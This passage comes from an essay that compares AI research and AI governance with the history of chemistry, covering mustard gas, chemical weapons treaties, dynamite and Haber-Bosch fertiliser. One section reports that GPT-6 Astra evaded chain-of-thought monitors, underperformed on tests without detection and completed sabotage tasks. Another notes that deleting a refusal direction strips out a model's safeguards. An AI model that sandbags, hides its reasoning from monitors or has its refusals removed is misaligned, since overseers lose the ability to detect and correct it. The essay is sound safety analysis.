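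This counts as a prediction because the theory suggested the training method. It is much weaker than Mendeleev's, since it gives the direction of a change but not its size. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, admired the experiment but did not think it was much evidence for the main claims. He found the experiments that edited intermediate steps of reasoning much more convincing. His assessment appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others.

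Some researchers also set tests that their own hypothesis can fail. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for internal features that respond to broken rules of grammar, and required each candidate to meet three criteria. Very few met all three across six models and thirteen kinds of error, and the paper reports the result as negative.

### Shared measures

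In the 1850s chemists still disagreed about whether a molecule of water contained one hydrogen atom or two. Most adopted a common set of atomic weights only after a congress at Karlsruhe in 1860, and Mendeleev's periodic table depended on those weights.

AI researchers share many benchmarks, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how much research these can support. The researchers gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Each agent had to write down its proposed method, with reasons, before it saw any results. A separate program then scored the trained model, partly on a benchmark the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top method scored better than the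 original model on this hidden benchmark.

Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. The fixes may also have reduced capability. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for lost capability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

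The written plans and hidden tests are good scientific practice, but the work itself is closer to a search. Agents try one method after another and keep whatever scores well, and nobody has to know why it works. Paul Ehrlich's laboratory found the first effective syphilis drug in 1909 in a similar way, by testing hundreds of arsenic compounds. One result counts against Guzey's advice that newcomers stop reading the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on flattery, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

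A search like this needs a trustworthy score. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem Guzey cared about. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble with such work. Training pushes agents to produce work that reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

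Researchers who study model honesty don't yet agree on what they are measuring, much as chemists before the 1860 Karlsruhe Congress didn't agree on what "atom" and "molecule" meant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its probes, though very good at ranking true statements above false ones, may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

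### Replication

Recent AI research does best at replication. Nanda reproduced the core claims about the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. In the original experiments, replacing an intermediate step worked better than replacing the final answer, but on some of Nanda's prompts the two worked about equally well. He expects the lens to miss important things and give many false positives, and says that basically no existing interpretability technique avoids these problems.

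Outsiders can run these checks on open models but not on Anthropic's models, because the company does not publish their weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Alchemists who wrote their recipes in coded language made their work similarly hard for others to check.

A Nautilus essay of August 2026 presents the alchemists as a model for careful work with AI. Its author had used AI agents to rewrite software that finds voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. Ten minutes into a presentation, a collaborator asked how the new version handled the edges of a survey. It handled them incorrectly, which made everything that depended on that step wrong too. The author now follows three rules and credits them to alchemy: check every output against the world, record where each result came from, and leave the final judgement to a person.

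This is good advice, but the error was found because a second person looked at the work and asked about it twice. Alchemists were careful at the furnace but much worse at letting other people check their work. The rules also protect a user from a model's mistakes without explaining why it makes them, so they would be just as useful if AI stayed at the alchemy stage. They also take time to follow, and Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, more than any person could check by rerunning them.

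### A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

Until recently, overseers had an easier way to learn what a model was doing. They could read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In November 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* could say that models which deceive strategically will reliably state their intention in their chain of thought, and will struggle to carry out complicated plans without doing so.

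In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that monitoring the model's chain of thought had become less reliable. The model card, quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

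OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence when the model is also better at avoiding them.

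Chemists' knowledge accumulated because their materials behave consistently. Red calx of mercury gives off the same gas today as it did for Lavoisier. A finding about one AI model, however, may not hold for the next. With Astra, capability rose while one of the main ways of observing the model got worse. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought. The Jacobian lens is a candidate, since it doesn't rely on what the model writes.

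AI research in 2026 is therefore more of a science than the alchemy Guzey describes, but well short of Mendeleev's chemistry. It has careful experiments and successful replications, but no agreed measures of what matters most for safety. Its theories predict the direction of an effect but seldom its size.

### Why better understanding also makes harm easier

Even if the hopeful view is right and AI becomes a mature science, it could still be used to cause harm. Chemistry's correct theory of how substances combine gave no guidance on which ones to make, and the mature science made both fertiliser and war gases possible, often in the same firms.

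Interpretability already has a case of this kind. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues described a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Chen and colleagues' agents edited that direction to help models resist jailbreaks. Anyone with an open model's weights can delete the same direction, and the model will then comply with many requests it was trained to refuse. The Jacobian lens could also come to be used for both protection and harm. Gurnee and colleagues removed a model's internal signs that it recognised a test and found malicious tendencies it had concealed, which is very useful to an auditor. Their training method put ethical principles into a model's reasoning, but the method doesn't require those principles to be good.

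How much this objection matters depends on the kind of harm. If a company accidentally builds a system that pursues the wrong aims, everyone who understands the fault has a reason to fix it, so better understanding mostly favours safety. Chemists made war gas deliberately, for armies that wanted it, so more knowledge made the weapon more effective. Better understanding helps against deliberate misuse of AI only if defenders can use it more easily than attackers, or if the people who have it can keep it from those who would misuse it.

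Even with accidents, the understanding has to come before developers build a system whose failure people could not survive. Chen and colleagues give a reason to worry that it may come too late. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training, but harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Researchers would then get feedback more slowly on alignment than on capability, and alignment could fall behind even if it kept improving.

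Developers also have to use a detector to check a model, not to train it. If they train a model until a lie detector no longer flags it, they may get a model that lies in ways the detector misses. And they have to be willing to delay or cancel a release when the detector finds a problem.

Soares expects that anyone who understands a network well enough to aim it will first learn how to make it more powerful. Nanda notes that the Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model is using but very little about how it computes them. An overseer can use the lens to see that a model is thinking about a trick, but an engineer learns much less from it about how to build a stronger model. If most interpretability progress is like this, Soares's first obstacle is less serious than he fears.

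## The view that AI is like mustard gas and should be restricted early

Some writers want governments to restrict the most dangerous AI systems, because scientific understanding gives little protection against people who want to do harm. Miller argues for this in his October 2024 essay, which he reposted in 2026, and mustard gas is his main example. He wrote it while taking a course from Dan Hendrycks's research organisation, the Center for AI Safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also groups AI with chemical weapons, so the two arguments probably aren't independent.

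### Miller's three chemicals

Miller finds the usual comparison between AI and nuclear fission boring. He takes three products of industrial chemistry and draws a different policy from each:

- **Mustard gas** had no use except as a weapon, so the best policy was never to make it. His AI equivalents include an automated designer of biological weapons and a self-improving system that surpasses people without learning to value their lives. He wants governments, particularly those of the United States and China, to start preparing an agreement against the spread of dangerous AI now.
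- **Dynamite** was equally useful to builders and killers. He would make AI tools of this kind widely available, above all to people who look for weaknesses, improve security and stop malicious use.
- **Leaded petrol** stayed on sale for about fifty years after critics warned that it was poisonous. He would give people who warn about a new AI system at least as much attention as people who insist there is no risk.

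Miller claims only that a particular AI system might be like mustard gas, not that AI as a whole is. Somebody therefore has to classify each system correctly before it does any damage. This is easy enough for a program that does one job, such as Amazon's tool for screening job applications, which turned out to be biased against women. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because the same model may screen applications, find flaws in software and answer questions about dangerous viruses, and so belong with all three chemicals.

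Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI as a whole with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. They think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the danger to national security. In their strategy, states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. States would also keep AI chips and the most capable models away from "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states), while competing to build chips and AI weapons of their own. Only the part about rogue actors draws on chemical controls, and it isn't a ban. Miller thinks nobody should make the AI equivalent of mustard gas, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly concerned with who gets it.

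### How mustard gas became a weapon

In Miller's account, chemists made mustard gas or something like it several times in the nineteenth century without anyone taking much notice. Then in 1913 an English and a German scientist were working on it in Berlin when a flask broke and spilled on the Englishman's leg. He spent two months in hospital, and his colleague reported the accident to the German Chemical Society. The German army used the gas four years later, and in 1925 "the world outlawed chemical weapons". Miller counts twelve years between when people recognised the danger and when they banned the gas.

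Chemists had recognised the danger long before 1913. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* lists syntheses by Despretz in 1822 and by Niemann and Guthrie in 1860, followed by a more reliable method in 1886. According to Hektoen International, the syntheses of 1822 and 1854 attracted no attention, but in 1860 two scientists separately noted that the substance was a severe irritant. The accident may have reminded German chemists of this, but it doesn't explain why an army wanted mustard gas in 1917, nearly three years into the war.

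The spread of gas masks is a better explanation. After the German army released chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915, both sides developed masks, and from 1916 the British had a respirator that protected soldiers well against most of the gases then in use. *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018) describes how chemists then looked for ways round the mask. One was to use a liquid that injures people through the skin, such as mustard gas, which is a liquid despite its name.

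By then Germany also had an organisation that could turn an old laboratory finding into a weapon. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the German gas programme, ran a Berlin institute that grew from fewer than 20 people in 1914 to close to 2,000 in 1918. To restrict mustard gas early, a government would have had to pick it out from the thousands of compounds that nineteenth-century chemists described, when no army had a reason to want it.

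The projects that might cause harm are easier to identify in AI than in chemistry, because several very large companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

German forces first fired mustard gas on 12 July 1917, against British troops near Ypres. The attack caused more than 2,100 casualties, according to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*, and within three weeks Allied casualties had equalled those from all gases in the previous year. *Wisdom from the past* reprints part of a 1920 report by three army doctors on 67 of the first patients. The doctors called it "poisoning of a new type", and 53 of the patients had used their gas helmets.

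### How many people gas killed

Poison gases of all kinds caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths in the First World War, according to *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008). The war killed between 9 and 10 million people, so gas accounted for about 1% of the deaths.

The figures are uncertain. Schummer estimates 300,000 deaths from gas, which would be about 3%, but he doubts this number. Many shells contained both explosive and poison, army doctors had little time to work out which had killed a man, and records from Eastern Europe and the Middle East are poor. Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, finds dependable totals for only four countries, and these add up to 496,000 killed and wounded. Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* counts 25,000 deaths on the Western Front and calls the Russian number unknown.

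Peace Magazine gives a higher share for gas, 4% of combat deaths, and says in the same paragraph that gas killed around 90,000 people. Together, these figures imply about 2.25 million combat deaths, but Schummer thinks that shells alone probably killed more than 5 million.

Mustard gas caused a minority of the war's gas deaths. Compound Interest (2023) attributes an estimated 85% of them to phosgene and diphosgene, which attack the lungs. Out of 90,000 gas deaths, that leaves at most 13,500 for mustard gas and every other agent, or roughly one in 700 of the war's dead. Mustard gas mainly disabled people by burning their skin and eyes. It stayed on the ground for days, and some survivors still had complications forty years later. A full count would also include cancers that nobody connected with the war.

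Someone who means the comparison literally is predicting a cruel weapon that injures a great many people and kills a small proportion of them. Miller's examples go much further and include an AI that kills all humans. Nothing in the history of mustard gas makes that more likely. Any case for an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, has to come from arguments about AI itself. We could still learn something from mustard gas about whether early restrictions work.

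### The bans of 1899 and 1925

Governments restricted gas before anyone used it on a large scale, whereas in Miller's sequence the weapon comes before the ban. In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, they promised not to use projectiles that spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A second agreement, in 1907, prohibited poison and poisoned weapons. All the major countries that later fought had ratified both, except that the United States never signed the 1899 declaration.

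The armies first worked around the wording of the 1899 declaration. French troops used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and Schummer points out that France could have argued that the filling was a liquid, not a gas. The chlorine at Ypres came from cylinders, which aren't projectiles. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium therefore describes the attack as circumventing the declaration, although it clearly broke the 1907 rule against poison. Other countries responded with their own gas, though neither agreement had an exception for retaliation. Mustard gas arrived in 1917, in shells, eighteen years after the declaration against such shells.

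The Hague agreements restricted poison gas early, and they failed. They had no inspectors, and the 1899 wording left an obvious gap, so their failure doesn't prove that early restrictions always fail. AI laws could easily have similar gaps. For example, if a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a developer can train a model just under that limit and give it more computing when people use it.

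The next attempt came at a 1925 Geneva conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, and countries without much of a chemical industry objected that they would be left defenceless while the producers kept their gas. The trade in chemicals with ordinary uses was also hard to control. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes this difficulty as the discovery of the dual-use dilemma. Export controls on AI chips raise the same two problems.

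The delegates settled for the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the protocol did not forbid countries to develop, produce or store gas. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. Miller's date of 1925 for when the world outlawed chemical weapons is therefore about seventy years too early.

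Italy and Iraq both used gas after ratifying the protocol. Italy had ratified it by 1928, and its aircraft dropped mustard gas in Ethiopia from 1935. Iraq ratified it in 1931 and used mustard gas and a nerve agent in its war with Iran in the 1980s, causing tens of thousands of casualties. *Mortality rate of people exposed to Mustard Gas during Iran-Iraq war* records that on 28 June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped seven mustard gas bombs on the Iranian city of Sardasht, four of which exploded in a crowded part of the centre. Schummer notes that nobody prosecuted Italy and that United Nations measures against Iraq achieved little.

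Research also continued. German industrial chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the late 1930s, supposedly while looking for insecticides, and the protocol did not stop them from stockpiling the agents.

The distinction between use and possession matters even more for AI than for mustard gas. A ban on use addresses the harm from an army or a criminal misusing an AI system, provided that people obey it. But it would do almost nothing to prevent harm from a superintelligence that its makers can't control. Stored gas shells are dangerous mainly to their guards, whereas a superintelligence could start causing harm before anyone decides to use it as a weapon. An agreement about superintelligence would therefore have to cover building it.

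Miller also writes that mustard gas never had any purpose other than destruction, which was true when armies adopted it but not afterwards. Doctors found that the gas had suppressed soldiers' bone marrow and lowered their white blood cell counts. As Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* explains, this suggested a treatment for leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers in which such cells multiply out of control. In the 1940s American researchers tried related compounds called nitrogen mustards on lymphoma patients, and these compounds became some of the first chemotherapy drugs.

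This is only a modest objection to restricting mustard gas, because a government can ban a weapon and still allow medical research on related chemicals. But it shows that it is hard to be sure a dangerous substance has no good use. People who classify an AI system as purely destructive could also overlook a good use.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The treaty that did outlaw chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It prohibits developing, producing, storing and transferring them as well as using them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out. The system has five main parts:

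1. **A definition by purpose.** A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds an amount that fits the purpose. The treaty needs this rule because factories use large quantities of poisonous chemicals such as chlorine for ordinary products.
2. **Schedules.** Three lists sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. Mustard gas is in Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, because industry uses so much of it, although it killed far more soldiers.
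3. **Declarations.** Members report their weapons, weapons plants and relevant civilian activities. In 2015, eighty countries declared activities of this kind, and 23 of the declarations concerned the most dangerous class.
4. **Inspections.** The OPCW's inspectors visit declared sites to check the reports, and the treaty also allows unannounced inspections.
5. **Destruction.** Members had to destroy their stocks by April 2012. Several missed the deadline, and the United States finished last, in 2023.

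All the stocks that members declared are now gone, which is the best evidence by far from chemistry for Miller's recommendation. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium says, though, that the problem has not completely disappeared. Syria joined in 2013 but seems to have left things out of its declaration, and investigators confirmed that sarin and chlorine were used in its civil war. Inspectors can report a violation, but the members have to agree on what to do about it. According to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, they disagreed so deeply about how to respond to allegations of chemical weapons use that their fourth review conference failed.

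The treaty also permits research, and a member may keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schummer objects strongly to this, arguing that knowledge of a new weapon nearly always leaks, so its inventor shares responsibility for everyone who later uses it. AI companies face a similar difficulty when they elicit a model's dangerous abilities to test their safeguards, because the testing itself creates some of the danger they want to study.

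### Law, deterrence or a poor weapon

The convention's success is a good precedent for AI only if countries held back because of the law. They may instead have held back because they did not want gas very much.

History News Network's *When chemical weapons killed 90,000* says that perhaps a million chemical casualties in the First World War brought "little overall military advantage". *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* agrees that gas never produced the hoped-for breakthrough, but calls it highly effective and tactically important. Armies used it in essentially every large battle, and it made up a growing share of their weapons. These judgements are compatible. Both sides had gas and masks, so gas could help a commander in a particular attack without helping either side win the war.

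Germany had large stocks of nerve agents in the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, and the Allies did not use their gas either. The Geneva Protocol might explain this, but so might fear of retaliation or doubts about the weapon. Schummer finds the protocol's effect difficult to assess.

The gas attacks on Ethiopia and Iran are more informative. Italy and Iraq had both ratified the protocol but used gas anyway, so the law was not decisive. Their use of gas also suggests that it had some military value. The victims had poor protection and could not easily reply in kind, so the threat of retaliation and the spread of masks probably did more than the law to prevent gas attacks elsewhere, at least until the 1990s. The law may still have helped more slowly, by giving later negotiators something to build on. The Geneva Protocol repeated much of the language of 1899, and the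 treaty of 1993 built on the protocol. But this took 94 years, and people who expect superintelligence soon don't think they have that long.

Aircraft are a useful comparison because someone did try to have them banned from war. After the First World War, the Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont appealed to the League of Nations and offered 10,000 francs for the best essay in favour of a ban. dynomight tells this story in *Maybe there's a pattern here?* and calls such a ban inconceivable a hundred years later. Aircraft differ from gas in that armies could not manage without them.

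AI seems much more like aircraft in this respect. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to be decisive for both economic and military power, and they advise governments to adopt AI weapons. If gas was relatively easy to give up because it was a poor weapon, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives little reason to expect a general ban on advanced AI. It gives more reason to hope for a narrow ban on something no army needs, such as a system designed to invent new diseases.

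However, a superintelligence might also be a poor weapon, if its owner can't control it. When the British first released chlorine, at Loos in September 1915, the wind was wrong and the gas caused many casualties among their own troops. A government that expected a superintelligence to harm its own side in this way would have a selfish reason not to build one. But governments would first have to accept something like Soares's argument that a single failure could kill everyone, and many experts don't accept it.

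### Chips as ingredients, training runs as factories

Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI versions of several chemical controls. Precursors are the ingredients from which people make a chemical weapon, and AI chips take their place in the scheme. A full set of counterparts would look roughly like this:

| Control on chemical weapons | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Export licences for precursors | Export licences for advanced AI chips |
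| Declaration of chemical plants | Declaration of data centres and large training runs |
| Schedules of chemicals | Lists of models, by computing used or by tested abilities |
| Inspectors at declared sites | Cameras, checks on chips, and programs that inspect code |
| Destruction of stocks | Verified scrapping of chips and deletion of models |

Of the controls on chemical weapons, export licences carry over best to AI. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries, coordinates export rules for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had obtained ingredients for its gas through ordinary trade. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar system for AI chips, in which every licence names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and officers visit the buyer to check that the chips are still there.

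Chips suit such a system because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power developers use for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Chips have an advantage over chemicals because a chip can be designed to report its rough location and stop working if someone moves it to the wrong country. According to the proposal, such features would not give perfect security.

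But a precursor is used up when someone makes gas from it, while a chip can train one model after another. Chemistry also fixes how much of each ingredient a tonne of gas requires, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. A limit on chips that works this year may therefore be too generous in a few years.

The finished products differ even more. Someone who steals the formula for a gas still needs ingredients and a plant, whereas stolen model weights are the whole product, can be copied at almost no cost, and take far fewer chips to run than the model took to train. Hendrycks and colleagues want much better security for weights for this reason, but security can't protect weights that a developer has already published.

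Training runs, like chemical production, need large, conspicuous buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find an undeclared data centre. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples and look for traces of a forbidden compound, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the code, which the company or government will want to keep secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI programs could inspect the code on site and report only whether the rules had been followed. It calls this speculative, and both sides would have to trust the programs.

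Schedules are also harder to write for AI. Mustard gas is as poisonous today as it was in 1917, so it can stay on the same list. Testers often discover new abilities in a model months after its release, and users can add more with extra training or better tools. A chemical sample behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, whereas GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in OpenAI's tests.

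The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, which addresses dual use directly. This approach would be especially useful for AI if it worked. It works for chemicals because quantity and equipment usually reveal the purpose. A company with ten tonnes of a nerve agent can't plausibly claim to be doing medical research. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has a lawful purpose, but a criminal may need only one copy of the model and a few hours to do harm, so quantity and equipment may not reveal the criminal's purpose.

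Destruction may be the hardest part of chemical weapons control to apply to AI. A country that burns its last shell needs a factory and time to make another, but when a company deletes a model, nobody can prove that there isn't a copy on a disk somewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues propose verified scrapping for chips, where it makes sense.

Chemical controls are therefore a fairly good model for slowing the spread of the ability to train powerful AI systems, but a poor one for getting rid of a dangerous system that already exists. Countries could store mustard gas for decades and then agree to burn it, but there may be no comparable way to eliminate an AI model that has spread. This difference gives some support to Miller's view that restrictions should come early.

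### Dynamite and the opposite advice

Dynamite came from the same period of industrial chemistry, and Miller uses it to argue for nearly the opposite policy. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 as a stable form of nitroglycerin, an unreliable explosive that had killed his brother Emil during an experiment in 1864. By 1874 Nobel had dynamite companies in more than ten countries. People used dynamite overwhelmingly for construction and mining, as dynomight notes, and Nobel did not get rich by selling weapons.

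It became a weapon almost at once. Miller writes that the Prussians used it to destroy French fortifications in 1870. He says the French couldn't respond in kind because their government insisted on licensing explosives and the arrangements weren't complete when war broke out. He concludes that people need access to a technology if their enemies have it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. According to dynomight, both sides used dynamite in that war. Both accounts could be true if the French got dynamite late, but then the harm from licensing was a delay. Prussia also had better artillery and got its army to the front faster, so it might well have won anyway.

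A more serious problem is that dynamite doesn't protect anyone against dynamite. When someone threw a bomb at police in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886, the police would have been no safer with dynamite of their own. Governments responded to such attacks by controlling who could have explosives and why, rather than by banning them or spreading them more widely. After a bombing campaign by Irish republicans, for example, Britain hurriedly passed a law in 1883 against making or possessing explosives for criminal purposes, but its mines and quarries went on using dynamite.

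Gas masks are a better example of what Miller wants to spread, since a mask protects its wearer and can't hurt anybody directly. But masks also helped attackers. Schummer describes masked troops advancing into positions their own side had just gassed. An AI system that finds flaws in software has this problem to a greater degree, because it helps companies repair their programs and intruders break into them. Wide access to such a system makes people safer only if companies repair the flaws before intruders use them.

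Nobel put his hopes in deterrence. He met the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1876 and told her that dynamite was too weak. He wanted a weapon so terrible "that wars should thereby become altogether impossible". In 1914 the armies of Europe had much better explosives than dynamite and went to war anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on deterrence, but their threat is to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, without destroying cities. Governments would need to know how close a rival is to finishing and be willing to act on that knowledge.

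Two people could agree about everything AI systems can do and still support opposite policies if one compares AI to mustard gas and the other to dynamite. The choice of policy should depend on how much peaceful use a system has, whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers, and whether anyone can still withhold the system. The answers can differ for two models from the same company.

The amount of peaceful use also affects whether a restriction is politically possible. When governments banned mustard gas, no industry depended on it. Within a few years of dynamite's invention, a ban would have stopped work in mines and tunnels across Europe and America. General-purpose AI already has many paying customers, so the mustard gas policy is most realistic for specialised systems that hardly anyone uses yet and for models that nobody has built.

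## The view that AI is like fertiliser, with large benefits and slow harms

Synthetic fertiliser is extremely useful, and most of the damage it does is unintended. Factories make it from the nitrogen in air, and roughly half of humanity eats food that depends on it. It also pollutes rivers and air, sometimes explodes in storage, and occasionally ends up in a bomb. Someone who compares AI with fertiliser expects AI to become an ordinary part of life, bring large benefits, and do harm mainly through side effects, accidents and diversion to uses its makers never intended.

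The argument has three steps:

1. Fertiliser and AI are both cheap, general products that a great many people use for ordinary work.
2. Most of the harm from fertiliser came from the total amount in use, and no single farmer caused it or could have prevented it.
3. Most of the harm from AI will therefore probably build up from ordinary use too, and governments should manage it much as they manage pollution.

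Hardly anyone has worked out the comparison between AI and fertiliser in detail. Briggs (2025), in *AI and the Dilemma of Technology*, opens with Fritz Haber and his method of making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. He writes that the discovery "fed millions through its application to fertilizer" and killed millions more through explosives, and guesses that it saved far more lives than it took. But he leaves out pollution, so he uses the history only as an example of dual use. He concludes that computers can't take over, and that the people to fear are those who think computers are infallible. These conclusions come from his view that AI is just statistical modelling, and Haber's story doesn't support them.

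Other writers compare AI with pollution, but usually with a pollutant other than fertiliser. Furze (2025), in *Digital Plastic*, calls AI-made media "digital plastic" because it is flexible, helpful, harmful and everywhere. An opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) compares companies that fill the internet with cheap AI content to companies that pollute to save money. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, wants people to adopt the term "information pollution" for such content. The closest match to the fertiliser comparison is *Attentional Eutrophication*, an online entry in the You On AI Encyclopedia, which likens limits on AI content to rules on fertiliser runoff. Eutrophication happens when excess nutrients in water make algae grow until they choke other life.

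None of these writers checks the comparison against what fertiliser actually did.

### From a famine warning to an ammonia factory

In September 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat-eating countries would run short of bread by about 1931. Crops need nitrogen, which makes up 78% of the air, but plants cannot use it in that form. Farmers relied on manure and imports such as Peruvian guano and Chilean saltpetre, which Crookes expected to run out within decades. He called on chemists to make fertiliser from the air.

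There was soon more than one way to turn nitrogen into fertiliser. *Caveman Chemistry*, a book of chemical projects, describes how Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro combined nitrogen with calcium carbide in a very hot furnace to make a fertiliser called cyanamide. World production of cyanamide grew from about 7,000 tons in 1907 to 120,000 tons in 1913.

Haber, then at the technical university in Karlsruhe, found a route that needed much less energy. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia:

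N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction also runs backwards. Heat speeds it up but also breaks ammonia apart, so a hot mixture contains very little ammonia. High pressure helps because the reaction turns four gas molecules into two, which take up less room. Haber combined high pressure with a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. He removed the ammonia as it formed and sent the remaining gas round again. In July 1909 he showed chemists from BASF a tabletop apparatus that used the rare metal osmium as its catalyst and made about half a cup of ammonia an hour.

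BASF's engineer Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, now called the Haber-Bosch process. His colleague Alwin Mittasch tried thousands of mixtures before settling on a cheap iron catalyst, and chemists took many decades to explain in detail how the catalyst worked. By 1912 a pilot plant was making a ton of ammonia a day. The full-scale factory opened at Oppau in 1913 and fixed about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in its first year, according to Slate (2013).

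### Explosives first, food later

Explosives also need nitrogen, and the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre when war broke out in 1914. The Oppau plant switched from making fertiliser to making raw material for shells. According to American Scientist, Bosch was worried about French bombers and proposed a much larger second plant in Saxony. By spring 1917 both plants were producing nitrate in bulk.

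*Experiments in integrity*, published in Science in School, reports that the Haber-Bosch process may have prolonged the First World War by at least 18 months. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) links nitrogen from the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. That figure is at best an upper limit, because it is about as large as common estimates of everyone who died in those wars, including victims of hunger and disease, and because armies had made explosives from other sources of nitrogen before 1914.

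Haber moved to Berlin in 1911 and later directed the German gas programme there. He won the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the ammonia synthesis. Dunikowska and Turko (2011), in *Fritz Haber, the damned scientist*, set the phrase "bread from air" beside "poison from air", which people also associate with his name. After the First World War, Haber turned part of the gas project into research on pest control. Schummer records that this research facility developed Zyklon B in 1922, under Haber's supervision. The Nazis later used it in the gas chambers of the Holocaust. Haber, who was of Jewish descent, left Germany in 1933 and died the following year.

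Most of the benefit came long after Haber's death. Coogan (2017), reading from a chart by Our World in Data, puts the share of people who relied on synthetic fertiliser at just 13% in the 1960s. Use grew quickly after 1945, partly because the United States could switch the ammonia plants it had built for explosives to fertiliser. Plant breeders also developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could take heavy doses without falling over. By 2013 the world was making more than 120 million tons of fixed nitrogen a year, about 16,000 times as much as Oppau in its first year.

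So anyone who judged the invention in 1920 would have seen a munitions process with a modest agricultural use. The food and the pollution both came later, when the process was used on a much larger scale. People who judge AI by its first few years could likewise underestimate both its benefits and its harms.

### How many people fertiliser feeds

The usual estimate is that synthetic nitrogen feeds about half of humanity. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on how much food the world would have grown without the fertiliser.

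Erisman et al. estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assume that without extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. In a rough version of the calculation, raising 1.9 by 20% gives 2.3 people per hectare, or 53% of 4.3. Fertiliser accounts for the remaining 47%, close to their published figure of 48%.

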